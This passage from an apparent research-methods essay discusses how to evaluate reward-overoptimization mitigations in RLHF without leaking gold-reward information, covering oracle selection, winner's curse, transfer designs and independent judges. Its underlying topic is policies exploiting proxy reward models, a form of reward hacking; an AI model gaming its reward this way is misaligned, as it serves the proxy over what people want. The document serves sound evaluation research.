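Oracle selection trains every setting on both gold models and reports the best setting on each. It reuses the selection scores as final scores, so the winner's curse inflates them. If all 12 settings were equally good and the seeds' errors independent, the best average of three seeds would be too high by about 0.94σ, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. Retraining the winners on three new seeds would avoid this bias but add 12 runs.

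In the transfer design, the researcher trains 48 runs on A, fixes one setting for each method, and trains each method on B at that setting with three new seeds. No gold score from B influences any choice. The design uses a little over half as many runs as oracle selection.

For a budget of $k$ trials, the researcher draws $k$ of a method's 12 settings at random, trains each once and keeps the best. The researcher then retrains that setting with three new seeds to get the final score, so two methods and two gold models take $4(k+3)$ runs. If people compare one answer per prompt with a reference, choosing a setting with $k = 4$ takes 4 × 512 = 2,048 comparisons. The full set of 36 evaluations would take 18,432, which few developers would pay for.

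A study that has trained all 96 runs can report all three results without further training. For the transfer result, the researcher finds the best setting on A and looks up its score on B. This score is free of the winner's curse because the researcher did not use B to choose the setting. Swapping A and B gives a second estimate. For the budget result, the researcher repeatedly draws $k$ settings, picks the best using one seed's scores, and averages that setting's scores on the other two seeds. There are 495 ways to draw four settings from 12, so a computer can quickly try them all. Plotted against $k$, the results resemble Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's expected-performance curve, but without the winner's curse.

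Ono and colleagues probably have most of the data for such an analysis. They swept the same KL coefficients for the Pythia and Qwen policies, so they could report how each policy performs with the other's best coefficient. But both policies used the same gold model, so this would test transfer between policies and proxies, not between gold models.

### Leaks that survive the procedure

A researcher who follows all seven steps can still use gold reward indirectly, most easily through the grid. Ono and colleagues tried values of 1, 5, 10 and 15 for AdvPO because its developers had used that range. If the developers chose it after seeing gold curves, as they may have, the range reflects gold results from similar testbeds. Jackson and colleagues' procedure has the same problem because it took each algorithm's range from its original paper, and many of those papers had tuned in the simulators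 that the new evaluation uses. A range derived from the reward's scale, such as 0.01 to 1 times its standard deviation, would be safer, though someone still has to choose its limits.

Repeated trials on one testbed are harder to see. A team may test 30 variants of an idea over a year and publish the best. Even if none of the variants makes a real difference, the best will look about 2σ better than it is, and the paper's stated grid will omit the discarded ones. Jackson and colleagues did a mild version of this openly. After ranking existing algorithms on nine datasets, they combined parts of the top two into a new method, which beat ReBRAC at every budget on six of the same nine datasets. The idea is sensible and the gain may be real, but the datasets used to choose the combination can't also serve as an independent test of it.

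The best protection is to keep one gold model unused until the method is final. Where this is impractical, researchers can restrict access to it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each algorithm 20 queries to the test domain, one per setting. As an alternative, they mention a differential privacy technique that adds random noise to each score before the researcher sees it. The noise limits how much researchers can learn about the peculiarities of one test set through repeated queries.

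Another leak arises when the gold model both labels the proxy's training data and scores the final policy. This makes the testbed easier than reality in one respect, because the proxy's errors come from limited data and model size, not from labels that systematically miss what people want. Settings tuned in such a testbed may be too weak for a proxy trained on human labels, and a second testbed built the same way has the same problem.

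A third model that supplied no labels can judge the final policies. In Ono and colleagues' experiment, the new method led by 30 points under this independent judge and by 39 under the gold model that had supplied the labels. Part of the difference may only reflect the independent judge being stricter, since it gave every method a lower win rate.

Kim and colleagues avoided the overlap by using 14 publicly available reward models as proxies, none of which they had trained on their gold model's labels. To check the gold model, they measured overoptimization against both its scores and the true answers to the math problems, then correlated each measure with 16 ways of evaluating reward models. The correlations ($r^2$) under the two standards differed by at most 0.11 for one policy model and by less than 0.01 for the other. This is reassuring for math, but essays and advice have no answer key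 that would allow the same check.

### Legitimate uses of oracle selection

Oracle selection suits some questions, as long as the results are clearly labeled as oracle-selected. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accepted it for judging an incomplete algorithm that may become useful once someone finds a rule for choosing its settings, but they did not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods. They also warned against comparing oracle results with baselines tuned in other ways.

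Tuning on gold reward can show that a good setting exists. If a new penalty reaches high gold reward at only one of 20 coefficients, it is not ready for developers to use, but the result gives researchers a reason to look for a signal they could use to find that coefficient.

It also allows a comparison of the best gold reward that two methods can reach. The result is only roughly an upper bound, because a developer might happen on a better value between two grid points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also note that oracle results can be pessimistic when a limit on queries leaves good settings untried. The reported score can also be too high by chance. A fine grid and a retest on new seeds bring the estimate closer to the true maximum.

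Oracle selection can also help isolate a mechanism. Ono and colleagues wanted to know whether their method works by keeping the policy where the proxy is reliable. They measured how often the proxy and gold models agreed on which of the policy's answers was better, and plotted this against KL distance. Agreement fell towards 50% (chance) under ordinary training but stayed around 60% under the new method. Each method had its best available settings, so a badly chosen coefficient is unlikely to explain the gap.

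Oracle tuning is most useful for negative results. If a mitigation loses to a plain KL penalty even when its settings are chosen by gold reward from a fine grid, a selection rule that doesn't use gold reward is very unlikely to make it win on that testbed, so the researcher need not look for one.
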